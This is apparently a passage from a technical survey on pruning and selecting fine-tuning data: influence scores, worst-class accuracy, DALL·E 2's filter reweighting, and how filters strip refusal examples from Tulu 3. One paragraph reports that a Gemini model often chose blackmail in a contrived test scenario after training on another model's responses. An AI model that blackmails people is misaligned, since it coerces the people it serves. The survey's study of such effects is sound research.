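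Agreement between rankings is weaker evidence. If two halves of a target set produce nearly the same order, the score is stable, but that order could still be wrong.

Training on each end of the ranking is a more direct test. The developer fine-tunes the intended model on the top 100 examples, the bottom 100 and a random 100 from the actual pool, then measures attack success. On GSM8K, this would have exposed the reversed activation score. Attack success varies a lot between these small runs, with standard deviations of up to 17.5 points in the maths experiments. If the standard deviation is 16 points, the developer needs three runs at each end to detect a gap of 29 points, the size of the GSM8K reversal, and 21 to detect a gap of 10 points, according to the formula given earlier for retraining noise. The batch size should also match the planned training run, because the top 100 maths problems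 did much less damage with a batch size of 50 than with 10 or 20.

Even this doesn't show that removing the top examples from a large pool will help. To check, a developer can repeat the removal test by Paulo and colleagues, retraining once without the top 20%, once without the bottom 20% and once without a random 20%. If the ranking is sound, harmful behaviour should be lowest without the top 20% and highest without the bottom 20%. The test should remove the same share of data that the developer plans to remove. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of Tulu 3 instead of 20%, the benefit of filtering disappeared for Llama 3.2 1B, and attack success rose back to 39.0%.

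A developer who finds a reversed ranking could flip it, but the flipped ranking would need a fresh test. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, flipping would change the AUC from 0.247 to 0.753, which is higher than the AUC with Qwen's own answers. Nobody has explained why that order reversed, however, and it could reverse again with the next pool or checkpoint.

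## Rare classes and groups in pruned training sets

Even a ranking that is right on average can lead a developer to delete examples the model needs for unusual cases. Most scores rate an example by its average effect over a validation or target set, and a rare kind of request makes up only a small part of that set. Pruning can therefore leave average accuracy almost unchanged while the model gets much worse at recognizing one class of image or handling one kind of harmful request.

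### How an average hides a rare case

Suppose a developer scores two training examples on 1,000 validation prompts, 10 of which concern a rare case. The first example slightly improves performance on every ordinary prompt. The second improves performance a lot, but only on the 10 rare prompts.

| | Effect on each of 990 ordinary prompts | Effect on each of 10 rare prompts | Total | Average with both groups weighted equally |
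|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.001 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |
| Second example | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The second example ranks lower, although its effect per prompt is fifty times as large. Weighting the two groups equally reverses the order. A small change in the validation set would also reverse it. With 20 rare prompts in 1,000, the first example would total 0.98 and the second 1.00.

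Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, build group weights into the score. They estimate τ_g(i), the average effect of training example i on validation group g, and combine the groups like this:

A(i) = Σ exp(β ℓ_g) τ_g(i) / Σ exp(β ℓ_g), summed over groups

Here ℓ_g is the model's loss on group g. With β = 0 all groups count equally, and with a very large β only the worst group counts. Jain and colleagues use β = 1, which gives more weight to groups the model handles badly. They delete every example with a negative score and retrain. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 67.2% to 76.0% on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 45.9% to 90.0% on a task of recognising blond hair in photographs. The method needs group labels only for the validation examples, but to calculate the scores they trained 100 models on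 random halves of the data, which would take far too much compute for most language models.

Weighting groups equally doesn't help much if one group's scores are naturally larger. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the gradient method LESS with equal numbers of validation examples from seven benchmarks. The average influence was much higher on general knowledge questions than on logic questions, even though the pool consisted mostly of reasoning data. LESS therefore favoured examples that scored well for general knowledge, but at two of three selection budgets the model did slightly worse on those questions than when it was trained on randomly selected examples.

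BIDS first puts the influence scores for each validation example on the same scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then repeatedly adds the training example whose influence on any one validation example most exceeds the selected set's average influence on that example. Llama 3 8B averaged 46.0 across seven benchmarks after training on 10% of the pool chosen by BIDS, compared with 44.9 for a random 10% and 44.4 for LESS. About two-thirds of the gain over random selection came from one instruction-following benchmark, and none of the seven tested refusal.

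### Rare examples and wrong labels

Difficulty scores tend to rank rare examples high, but they rank mislabelled examples high too. EL2N, for instance, depends only on the predicted probabilities and the label. Suppose a classifier gives two photographs a 10% chance of showing a waterbird. One shows a duck in a forest, correctly labelled as a waterbird, and the other shows a sparrow mislabelled as a waterbird. Both score √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27, so a score cutoff would keep both or remove both. Loss has the same problem with refusals, since a correct refusal of an unfamiliar harmful request may have just as high a loss as a mistaken refusal of a harmless one.

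In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) randomly changed 30% of the training labels in three classification datasets. They then pruned by EL2N and by forgetting, which counts how often a model learns an example and later gets it wrong again. Accuracy collapsed when they deleted the lowest-scoring examples first, as the inventors of both methods recommend, because the mislabeled examples scored highest and so stayed in the training set longest. Deleting the highest-scoring examples first fixed this. On two of the datasets, using EL2N in this reversed order did about as well as first deleting the examples known to be mislabeled.

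Deleting the most difficult examples is risky when the pool contains rare classes. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with some classes made much smaller than others. Deleting the most difficult images removed a disproportionate share of the small classes and made the model worse. According to *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025), annotators are more likely to mistake a rare class for a common one than the reverse, so a rare class can also lose examples to bad labels before pruning starts.

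Tracking an example throughout training gives more information than a single score. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, compared difficult but correctly labelled medical images with mislabelled ones. The model's uncertainty could follow nearly the same curve for both, but its predictions usually came to match the labels on the correct images and kept disagreeing with them on the mislabelled ones. The researchers therefore add up the uncertainty over all passes through the data, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. A strongly negative total suggests a wrong label. A correct example so unusual that the model never learns it would still look mislabelled.

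Language data can be harder to clean. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) reports a test on deliberately mislabeled sentence pairs. The score tested should turn negative for probable mistakes, but it did so for only 6% of these pairs.

### DRoP's comparison of pruning methods

The most detailed evidence on weak classes comes from image classification, where every example has a class label. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) compared random pruning with five other methods: EL2N, GraNd, forgetting, dynamic uncertainty (how much the model's confidence in the right class fluctuates during training) and a method that tries to cover the whole range of images. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, which have 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 classes, and measured both average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst class.

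The table gives worst-class accuracy after keeping 30%, 50% and 80% of the data, averaged over three training runs. The last column uses the class quotas explained below.

| Dataset and share kept | Full dataset | Random | GraNd | Forgetting | Random with DRoP quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 84.8% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 84.8% | 80.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 85.9% |
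| CIFAR-10, 80% | 84.8% | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 35.8% | 24.7% | 12.3% | 26.3% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 35.8% | 30.1% | 31.7% | 34.0% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 35.8% | 33.0% | 39.0% | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 30% | 17.8% | 8.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 50% | 17.8% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 80% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.2% | 16.9% |

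Heavy pruning by score sometimes greatly reduced accuracy on the worst class. When 30% of TinyImageNet was kept, worst-class accuracy was 1.0% with both GraNd and forgetting scores, compared with 8.7% with random pruning. On CIFAR-10, however, both scores beat random pruning at every training-set size.

High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some classes. Dynamic uncertainty was arguably the best method for average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but among the worst for weak classes. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed every example of some classes. It tended to prune most heavily in classes the model already found difficult, which lowers the average least.

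Light pruning can instead improve accuracy on weak classes. Vysogorets and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pote and colleagues, who found that weak classes improved over full training when EL2N pruning kept 80% to 90% of the data. Similarly, the table shows that keeping 80% of CIFAR-100 with GraNd gave a worst-class accuracy of 39.0%, against 35.8% for the full dataset. This is probably because pruning by these scores first removes easy images, which come mostly from easy classes, so difficult classes make up more of what remains. The benefit isn't dependable, since GraNd lowered worst-class accuracy on TinyImageNet when it also kept 80%.

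Small differences in the table mean little. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and the researchers used half of the test set for validation. With only about 50 images left per class, one image changes a class's score by about 2 points. The classes in these datasets also start at equal size, so the worst class is the most difficult one rather than the rarest. In a separate test, the researchers made TinyImageNet's classes uneven, with the largest 2, 5 or 20 times the size of the smallest. Random pruning with DRoP quotas consistently beat EL2N in that test, both on average and for weak classes.

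### Why deleting easy examples may not help

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Each example is a single number x. Class 0 follows a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and class 1 follows a wider one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier picks a threshold t and assigns everything above it to class 1. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are

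R₀(t) = Φ((μ₀ − t)/σ₀) and R₁(t) = Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁)

If the classes are the same size, the threshold with the fewest errors overall is about −0.17. It misclassifies 4.8% of class 0 and 12.1% of class 1, so the wider class is the weak one. The threshold that is best for the worse-off class makes the two rates equal:

t = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀)/(σ₀ + σ₁)

This gives a threshold of −0.33, where both classes have an error rate of 9.1%. The average error rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%. Ordinary training will produce this threshold if the class sizes are in the ratio σ₀ : σ₁, which is 1 to 2 here, so a developer can protect the weak class by deleting half of class 0 at random.

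Deleting easy examples leaves the best threshold where it was. Suppose that each class has 1,000 examples and the developer removes those closest to the class averages. This takes more from class 0, whose examples are packed more tightly, so the class sizes move in the right direction. But the deleted examples were far from the threshold, so a threshold of −0.17 still gives 48 errors in class 0 and 121 in class 1. Error counts at nearby thresholds don't change either, so the best threshold stays the same. Randomly deleting half of class 0 instead cuts its errors from 48 to 24. Class 0 then adds fewer errors to the total, and the best threshold moves in favour of class 1.

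The proof covers one-dimensional data and a few higher-dimensional cases that reduce to one dimension. It doesn't cover neural networks, but it shows how a pruned set can have better class proportions without producing a fairer model.

### DRoP quotas

DRoP sets how many examples to keep from each class and chooses them at random. The developer first trains a preliminary model on the full dataset and measures its accuracy r_k on validation examples from each class k. To keep a share d of the whole dataset, the developer then keeps this share of class k:

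d_k = d(1 − r_k)/Z, with Z = Σ (1 − r_k) N_k / N

N_k is the class size, N is the dataset size, and Z scales the counts to add up to the intended total. The number of examples kept from a class is therefore proportional to its error rate times its original size.

Suppose there are three classes of 1,000 examples each, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50%, and the developer wants to keep 1,800 examples. The error rates are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 5, which gives quotas of 225, 450 and 1,125. The third class has only 1,000 examples, so the developer keeps all of them and shares the remaining 125 places between the other two in the ratio 1 : 2. The final quotas are 267, 533 and 1,000.

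Random pruning with class quotas, keeping half of CIFAR-100, raised worst-class accuracy to 45.3%, from 35.8% with the full dataset. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.7%, about a point lower than with ordinary random pruning. Training on the full dataset with extra weight on difficult classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points, so pruning worked better than reweighting in this case. Adding quotas to random pruning improved worst-class accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and size in the table.

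Using scores to choose examples within each class was less reliable. When the researchers combined DRoP quotas with GraNd, worst-class accuracy rose in five of the nine combinations and fell in four. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) used EL2N to keep the most difficult 5% of each class in CIFAR-10, which kept the classes balanced. Average accuracy was 14.98%, compared with 10% for guessing and 55.52% for the worst of 30 random subsets.

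The quota formula gives a class with no validation errors a quota of zero, which is a problem for rare groups. If only a few validation prompts cover some kind of harmful request, an unsafe model can refuse all of them by luck, and the developer would then delete every training example that shows a refusal of that kind. Even a model that reliably refuses such requests may depend on the examples that the quota removes. Keeping a minimum number of examples per group would prevent this.

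### How filtering changed DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI's 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* documents the same kind of loss in a deployed system. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, which generates images from text, on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Before training, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and it preferred deleting harmless images to missing harmful ones. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

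To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", where the unfiltered model already favoured men, the filtered model showed men almost exclusively. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers might also be biased.

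The correction didn't require anyone to label images by gender. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and multiplied the training loss of each remaining image by

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI illustrates reweighting with a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered set but a third of the filtered one. A classifier that recognises only the animal gives dogs a weight of 1.5 (0.5/0.33) and cats a weight of 0.75 (0.5/0.67). Each remaining dog then counts twice as much as each remaining cat, which restores the original balance.

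OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier, because one that learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, since all of them had passed the filter, and would correct nothing. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts OpenAI had found.

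Word counts are only a rough measure of what a model learns, as OpenAI notes. Reweighting also can't bring back a group that the filter has removed completely. OpenAI used a more direct remedy for the next version of the system. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made the filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### Groups without labels

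Conversations in a fine-tuning pool have no equivalent of a class label. A developer can ask a language model to sort them by topic or type of harm, as Pham and colleagues did to balance their safety examples, but this protects only the groups that someone thought to name. The number of possible groups also grows quickly. Twenty types of harm, ten languages and five styles of request make 1,000 combinations, so a pool with 5,000 refusals would average five per combination and probably have none for many.

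There is no general way to find the groups that matter without labels. Jain and colleagues point out that for any classifier that makes mistakes, one can define a group made up only of those mistakes, on which accuracy is zero. They argue that useful groups have more structure, because the model relies on different training examples for them than for the rest. To find such groups automatically, their method takes each class, finds the direction in which the validation examples' attribution scores vary most, and splits the examples along it. Training on the data pruned this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 76.0% using labelled validation groups, and 83.8% compared with 90.0% on blond hair. But they set the split so that the weaker group contained 35% of each class, and a case that makes up 1% of the prompts could go unnoticed in a group that large.

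In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing scores protect hidden groups when those groups aren't labelled. They used ten datasets in which most examples of a class share a misleading feature. In one, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the water and then fail on waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land tend to be difficult for such a model, so keeping difficult examples should help it.

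Keeping the 40% of examples with the highest EL2N scores gave higher worst-group accuracy than random selection on six of the eight image datasets, with one tie. On both text datasets, it gave lower worst-group accuracy. When classifying online comments as toxic or not, accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 77.4% after random selection, and on MultiNLI it was 46.0%, compared with 60.5%. Two datasets can't show that this holds for text in general, but they are closer to a fine-tuning pool than the image datasets are.

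Balancing the groups did not guarantee better results either. When the researchers used the true group labels to build very small training sets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing the most difficult examples led to lower accuracy on the worst-performing group than choosing the easiest or choosing at random. In another test, excluding the 3% of examples with the highest scores helped in several cases where keeping the most difficult ones had failed, probably because many of the excluded examples were mislabelled or too unusual to be useful.

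Fine-tuning experiments also give little reason to rely on difficulty scores. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five of them on three language-model tasks and found that random selection was often as good or better. A method designed to cover the full range of the data did best when the data was diverse and the training set small. Coverage makes examples from an unnamed group more likely to be kept, but only if the similarity measure separates that group from the others. If the measure mostly reflects topic, it would rate a refusal to explain how to make a poison and a helpful answer to the same question as nearly identical, and a method that avoids near-duplicates could keep only one of them.

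OpenAI's reweighting method might be easier to transfer because it needs no group labels. A developer who still has the original pool could train a simple classifier to distinguish it from the pruned one, look at the kinds of conversation the classifier assigns most confidently to the original, and restore some of those conversations. A kind that the pruning removed completely would be easiest to spot, as long as the classifier can recognise it.

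## Refusal examples in pruned fine-tuning sets

A filter for unsafe data can delete refusals by mistake, but hardly anyone has counted how often this happens. Some of the best evidence comes from Reddy and colleagues, who report the share of each part of Tulu 3 that their filters removed to make SafeTulu.

Safety datasets make up 11.8% of the fine-tuning data in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024): 50,000 examples each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline for various reasons. Training without this data lowered the model's average score on safety benchmarks from 93.1 to 74.7 but left most of its other skills about the same. A developer who prunes a dataset and tests the resulting model only on knowledge, maths and coding might therefore not notice even if pruning had removed all the safety data.

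Developers sometimes delete refusals on purpose. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, removed every response containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" from a general instruction set to keep the model from learning contradictory refusals. This left about 300,000 examples. The filter matched only the wording, so it would have deleted correct refusals too. That did little harm because the researchers were adding WildJailbreak's own refusals. Someone who reused the filtered set without WildJailbreak would start with few refusals, and pruning could remove most of those.

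### What SafeTulu's filters removed

Both of Reddy and colleagues' filters removed 20% of the whole pool, but they removed the safety subsets at about twice that rate.

| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient score | Removed by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| Hard-coded answers about the model's identity | 54.2% | 87.5% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
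| Three maths sets | 7.9% to 19.4% | 15.4% to 15.6% |

The judge actually flagged fewer examples than these figures suggest, since random tie-breaking accounts for the roughly 15.5% removed from maths and code. If the random draw removed the same share of unflagged examples everywhere, then the share f that the judge flagged in each subset follows from

f + 0.155 (1 − f) = removal rate

By this calculation, the judge flagged about 20% of WildJailbreak and 34% of WildGuardMix as unsafe, or about 27,000 examples in total. It flagged about 5% of the whole pool, or 50,000 examples. More than half of the examples it flagged therefore came from two datasets meant to make models safer.

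The rubric probably explains this. The judge read the request and the response together, and the rubric assigns 3 points out of 5 to text that briefly mentions weapons, self-harm or crimes. A refusal to help with a crime usually fits that description.

The gradient filter can make the same mistake for a different reason, because its score does not subtract similarity to safe responses. The one removed WildJailbreak example that Reddy and colleagues print is a refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." One example that the filter kept is a longer refusal, which declines to help with dogfighting and suggests legal activities with dogs instead. The removed WildJailbreak examples were also 21% shorter than the remaining ones, which would be consistent with the filter removing many short stock refusals. But two examples are weak evidence, and the difference in length could have other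 causes.

We don't know how many refusals SafeTulu lost. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix also contain harmless requests with helpful answers, which teach a model not to over-refuse, and Reddy and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately. The gradient filter removed about 40,200 of the 100,000 examples in these datasets. If, for illustration, half of the 100,000 were refusals, the filter could have removed anywhere from none to about 80% of them. Tulu 3 and SafeTulu are both public, so anyone could label the removed examples to get a better estimate.

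However many refusals pruning removed, attack success still fell on all four models. The models may not have needed the removed refusals, because about 60,000 examples from the two datasets remained and many refusals can substitute for one another. Reddy and colleagues tested only general safety, so they could have missed a drop in safety on one kind of harm.

Repeating an example doesn't protect it from pruning, because identical examples get identical scores. Lambert and colleagues repeated each of Tulu 3's 24 hard-coded prompts ten times to make 240 examples. The gradient filter removed 54.2% of these, the share it would remove by deleting all ten copies of 13 prompts. A developer who copies a rare refusal ten times to strengthen it could therefore lose every copy at once.

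### Removing more than 20%

Reddy and colleagues also varied how much data they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B, but they tested random removal at only one size. The table gives attack success rates with standard errors over three runs.

| Share removed | Gradient score | LLM judge | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 ± 1.5% | 38.0 ± 1.5% | 38.0 ± 1.5% |
| 5% | 35.0 ± 1.5% | 36.3 ± 1.9% | not run |
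| 10% | 33.7 ± 1.2% | 35.0 ± 1.5% | not run |
| 20% | 30.3 ± 0.3% | 39.0 ± 1.6% | 40.0 ± 0.6% |
| 40% | 39.0 ± 0.6% | 43.0 ± 2.5% | not run |

With the gradient score, attack success rose by nearly 9 points between 20% and 40% removal, far more than it varied between runs. Reddy and colleagues suggest that filters eventually run out of harmful examples and start deleting data that supports safety. Refusals could well be among the deleted data, since the filter had already removed two-fifths of the safety subsets at 20% removal. But the researchers don't report which subsets lost data at 40%, so this explanation is untested.

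Training on less data could also explain the rise. The sweep has no random control at 40%, but the judge's run at that setting is a rough substitute. If the judge flagged only about 50,000 examples, nearly seven-eighths of the 376,000 removed in that run were picked at random. Attack success was 43.0% after this mostly random removal, 4 points higher than with the gradient score. The gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it could be chance, but the gradient ranking may still have been better than random.

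Training length is another possible cause. Reddy and colleagues list only one number of training steps, 2,297. If they used it for every run, the model saw each remaining example about 1.7 times as often after the 40% cut as with the full pool.

The 5% cut gives some indication of how many refusals can be removed from a large pool without raising attack success. At that size, nearly all the removed examples were ones the judge had flagged, so the cut probably removed about a quarter of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Attack success was no higher than with the full pool.

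Putting the safety subsets back after the 40% cut and retraining would test whether losing them caused the rise. Reddy and colleagues' online tool lets users filter only chosen subsets, so a developer can exempt the safety data, but any harmful examples in those subsets would then stay in the pool.

### Why refusal is easy to remove

In Rosser and Lee's OLMo 3 experiment, refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. They then tested the reverse by adding documents to a training set of coding problems, which alone had not made the model refuse more often. When they added the 25% of documents that the LLM judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned and were more common than in the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%.

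The added documents were therefore enough to teach refusal. Rosser and Lee report no control with a random 25% of the sample, so this result doesn't show that the ranking was precise. A random quarter would contain about a quarter of the sample's refusals, which might also have been enough to teach refusal.

Refusals are probably easy to filter out because they are rare. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compared the original responses to 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data with new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 210 prompts, 89 of them from WildGuardMix, had at least one refusal between the two responses, so at most 2.1% of the original responses were refusals. At the same rate, Rosser and Lee's sample of 25,000 documents would contain at most about 525 refusals, while a 10% cut removes 2,500 documents.

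The same scarcity makes refusals easy to prune by accident. Suppose a developer prunes this sample to remove unhelpful or repetitive answers. Refusals are often both, so all 525 could be in the worst-scoring 10%. If they were, the remaining 90% would still teach the model to use bold text and present both sides of a question, because almost any assistant data teaches those habits, but it would contain no examples of refusal. Removing a random 10% would leave about 470 refusals.

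Google DeepMind also studied a behaviour that was harder to remove. After training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, Gemini 3 Flash often chose blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Deleting the 540 prompts where either the Gemini or the original OLMo response contained roleplay hardly changed this, but keeping those prompts and using the OLMo responses did.

Refusal examples may also affect other behaviour. When the researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on the original OLMo responses but used Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses for the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, blackmail became more common. However, almost every substitution they tried affected blackmail, so the effect may not be specific to refusals.

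Later preference training can also weaken refusal, even if every refusal example stays in the fine-tuning pool. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire traced part of one such weakening to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance with harmful requests and the rejected one discouraged it.

### How four selectors changed refusal

All of these experiments removed data to change a particular behaviour. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues studied how selecting data for general usefulness affects refusal. They took Llama 3.1 8B, already trained as an assistant by its maker, and fine-tuned it on 10% of the tokens in a pool of about 300,000 pairs. They scored examples during training, selected them for highest loss, best quality ratings or widest topic coverage, and compared the results with random selection over three seeds.

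The enrichment ratio in the table is the share of selected examples that contain refusal markers, divided by the share of examples in the whole pool that contain them. The last row shows results for a selector that Zeng and colleagues designed to keep the mix of behaviours unchanged.

| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Enrichment of refusal markers | Reported drift |
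|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | about 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 1.47 | 0.36 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| Alignment-aware | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 1.05 | 0.13 |

Selecting examples by loss and by quality produced models with nearly the same task score, but their refusal rates on harmful requests differed by 8.2 points. Quality selection increased refusals of harmful requests, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones by half. Loss selection had the worst combination, with fewer refusals of harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones.

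Zeng and colleagues claim that the selected data predicts the direction of these changes. This holds well for over-refusal, where the selectors that most over-represent refusal markers also produce the most over-refusal, and the rest follow in the same order. It fails for harmful requests, since loss selection over-represented refusal markers by 25%, yet the refusal rate on those requests was 4.3 points lower than with random selection. A passage in the paper's appendix contradicts this result by describing loss selection as improving refusal of harmful requests.

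One possible explanation is that the label counts all refusals, appropriate or not. Llama 3.1 already refuses most harmful requests, so standard refusals have a low loss, and selecting high-loss examples would tend to skip them. High-loss refusals are more likely to have unusual wording or to reject a harmless request. Training on many of these could increase over-refusal without teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Counting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately in the selected data would test this.

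Other evidence suggests that some refusals are much more useful than others. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* examined 100 refusals and 100 helpful answers and found that some examples mainly affected model features other than those they seemed intended to change. Retraining without those examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points over training on all 200. The scores are also sensitive to how they are calculated. Dividing each score by the length of the example's gradient, a common adjustment, produced scores that correlated at −0.80 with the original ones and reversed the expected order of refusals and helpful answers.

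A selector with an enrichment ratio above 1 can still discard most of the refusals. Suppose 5% of the 300,000 examples, or 15,000, are refusals (an invented share). If a selector keeps 30,000 examples with a ratio of 1.25, 1,875 of them are refusals. The share of refusals rises from 5% to 6.25%, but seven-eighths of them are discarded. Whether this matters depends on how many refusals training requires, and on whether the discarded ones include the only examples of some harm.

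### Problems with the drift scores

Zeng and colleagues summarise each selector's effect in a drift score, which combines eight measures of behaviour:

D = √ Σⱼ (Δⱼ / σⱼ)²

Here Δⱼ is the difference from random selection on measure j, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that measure across random-selection runs with different seeds. No single term can exceed the total, so σⱼ must be at least |Δⱼ| / D.

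With loss selection, the refusal rate on harmful prompts changed by 4.3 points and the reported drift is 0.42. For both figures to be right, the refusal rate would have to vary by at least 10 points between seeds. With quality selection, over-refusal rose by 4.8 points and the reported drift is 0.36, which implies a standard deviation of at least 13 points for a rate that averages only 9.6%.

If refusal rates varied by 10 points, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of more than 8 points, and loss selection's 4.3-point fall would be well within the noise. The task scores have reported uncertainties of only 0.3 to 0.5 points, so it seems more likely that Zeng and colleagues didn't calculate the drift scores by their published formula. With a standard deviation of 1 point for harmful refusal, loss selection would have a drift of at least 4.3, ten times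 the reported value. The formula also allows weights on the measures, but the paper describes these as a way to emphasise safety, which would make the scores larger.

The paper's significance test resamples the paired differences between each selector and random selection, and counts a change as real if the 95% interval excludes zero. With only three seeds, this happens whenever all three differences have the same sign, which chance alone produces a quarter of the time. Zeng and colleagues then correct for testing eight measures, but three pairs of runs are too few for any such procedure to be dependable.

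The refusal rates are therefore suggestive at best. The same three researchers wrote the study of staged training, whose numbers also deserved little weight. This paper's mathematical argument that equal task scores don't guarantee equal refusal rates is sound and doesn't depend on the experiment. The experiment needs to be repeated with more seeds to establish the size and direction of each selector's effect.

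### Matching the pool's mix of behaviours

The alignment-aware selector tries to keep the efficiency of a normal score without changing the mix of behaviours. From the pool P, it chooses a set S within the budget to maximise

Σ s(xᵢ) + λ c(S) − ρ ‖μ(S) − μ(P)‖²

The first term adds up an ordinary score s, such as a quality rating, over the selected examples, and c(S) rewards coverage. μ(S) and μ(P) list the share of examples with each labelled attribute in the selected set and in the pool. The attributes include length, subject, refusal, hedging and agreement with the user. A larger ρ makes the selector match the selected set's shares more closely to the pool's.

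The algorithm adds one example at a time, and the penalty changes an example's score by approximately

−2ρ ⟨μ(S) − μ(P), a(x)⟩

where a(x) is the example's own list of attributes. Suppose refusals make up 5% of the pool but only 2% of the examples selected so far. Counting only the refusal attribute, with ρ = 5, each refusal gets a bonus of 2 × 5 × 0.03 = 0.3. A refusal with a quality score of 0.5 then beats an ordinary answer with 0.7. The bonus shrinks as the share of refusals rises and becomes a penalty above 5%.

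In the reported results, this selector kept nearly all of quality selection's gain in task score, and its refusal rates stayed within a point of random selection's. Compared with quality selection, it lowered over-refusal by 3.9 points but also lowered refusal of harmful requests by 3.2 points, so a developer who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers might prefer quality selection.

An ablation started from quality selection, with a drift of 0.36, and added parts of the constraint. Drift was 0.29 with topics balanced, 0.21 with style balanced, 0.18 with refusals balanced and 0.13 with the full method. Task scores stayed between 71.3 and 71.6. Given the problems with the drift scores, their order is more informative than their sizes. The ablation includes no refusal rates, so it doesn't show how well balancing refusals alone preserves refusal behavior.

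The method also uses the pool as its target. If the pool has too few refusals, the selected set will too, and the penalty will make the selector less likely to add more.

The penalty protects only labelled attributes. Zeng and colleagues label the type of response and the broad subject, but not the kind of harm. The selector could replace every refusal about a rare poison with a refusal about malware, and the penalty would not change. Adding labels doesn't fully solve this, because the penalty compares the share of each attribute separately and ignores combinations of attributes, as this invented case shows.

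| Type of example | Pool of 1,000 | Selected 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical refusals | 10 | 0 |
| Other refusals | 40 | 5 |
| Medical answers | 90 | 10 |
| Other answers | 860 | 85 |

Refusals make up 5% of both sets, and medical examples make up 10% of both, so the penalty is zero. Yet the selected set has no medical refusals. To prevent this, a developer would have to treat "medical refusal" as a separate attribute.

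Label errors are a further problem for rare attributes. Suppose 1% of the pool consists of refusals, and a classifier misses 5% of them and wrongly labels 1% of everything else as refusals. About half of the examples labeled as refusals would then be mislabeled. Zeng and colleagues correct their enrichment ratios for known error rates, which in this case would recover the true share of 1%. The correction can't identify which labels are wrong, so the selector could still fill much of its refusal quota with examples that aren't refusals.
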